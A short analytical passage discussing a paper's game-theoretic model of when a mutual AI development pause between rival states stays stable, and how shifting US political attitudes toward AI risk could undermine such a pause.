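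A weakness of any moratorium that rests on self-interest is that it depends on how much rivals fear losing control of AI. Under the equations in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, if two rivals are equal and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable only if both think losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each would still race if it expected the other to. If the loser got 30% of the value of winning, the pause would be stable from about 0.8 times, so rivals would not have to fear losing control as much if defeat were milder.

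The paper argues that governments are becoming more afraid of AI, and cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety as one sign. But President Trump cancelled the order's basic safety reporting rules soon after taking office, as Arbel and Tokson recount, and in September 2026 he was still dismissing warnings about AI, although the heads of several leading companies had become more worried by then. A pause between states would depend on whether the two presidents shared that worry, and could end if either stopped being afraid.
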